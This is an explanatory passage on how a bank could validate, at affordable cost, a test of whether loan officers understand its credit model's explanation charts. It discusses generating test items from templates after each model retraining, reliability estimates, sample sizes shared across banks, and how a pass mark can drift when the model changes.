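The full plan takes about 410 people, several months and a lot of expert time. Other validation projects have been larger. Lau and colleagues, for example, needed six studies with 1,341 people for their 13-item scale. If the bank retrains its model every three months, it will replace the model before it knows whether the test predicts decisions at work, so a developer could reasonably conclude that validation is only for systems that don't change.

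One response is to use fewer human participants. *CoAX* (2026) presents a computer model of how people interpret explanations, partly to reduce the need for costly human studies. Such a model could help the bank discard confusing charts early, but researchers would first have to check it against data from loan officers.

A better response is to validate the procedure for writing the test instead of one set of 20 files. The bank can describe each file by a template:

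- The most important factor favours the applicant, and the next two count against them.
- Two applicants differ only in one factor, and the model approves one and refuses the other.
- The model refuses an applicant whom most officers would approve.

After an update, software searches the archive for new files that fit the templates, and the answer key comes from the new model. Test developers already generate items from fixed rules. *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* suggests that when the attribute is narrow and the rules produce a large pool, developers can choose items mainly on statistical grounds. The Feature Understandability Scale by Rossberg and colleagues is reusable because the same statements apply to any input feature of the same type. They planned their sample to cover a range of both features and people.

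Drawing new files from such a pool has some mathematical support. Ellis and Sijtsma's *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that for long tests made of randomly drawn items with uncorrelated errors, reliability grows as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, even if the items measure several attributes. The bank could therefore estimate the reliability of future forms without assuming that understanding is one-dimensional, though the proof does not show that the files measure understanding.

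The procedure would need to be validated on several models because, according to generalizability theory, we can't estimate how much results vary between models using data from only one. Suppose a group of banks runs the full plan on four models, with 1,640 people, then checks each update with 60 officers, half of them without charts. By the fifth update, the shared procedure would have used 1,940 people, compared with 2,050 for five separate validations. Each 60-officer check would detect a 15-point advantage for the charts about nine times in ten, but a 10-point advantage only about six times in ten.

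After an ordinary model update, the scoring guide for written answers and the evidence that officers think about the charts while answering should still apply. But the files may become easier or harder, so a pass mark of 16 could become more lenient or stricter without anyone noticing. An update can also change the kind of mistakes the model makes, and then the bank no longer knows whether high scorers will catch them. Templates written for bar charts would not suit written rationales from a language model at all.

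The shared procedure therefore answers the cost objection well when a bank is comparing charts, because the bank can test both designs on the current model and needs no fixed pass mark. It answers the objection only partly for certification, because a bank that lets officers overrule the model if they pass a test would have to check the pass mark and the link between test scores and real decisions after every substantial update. A bank that can't afford those checks should not use the test to decide who may overrule the model.
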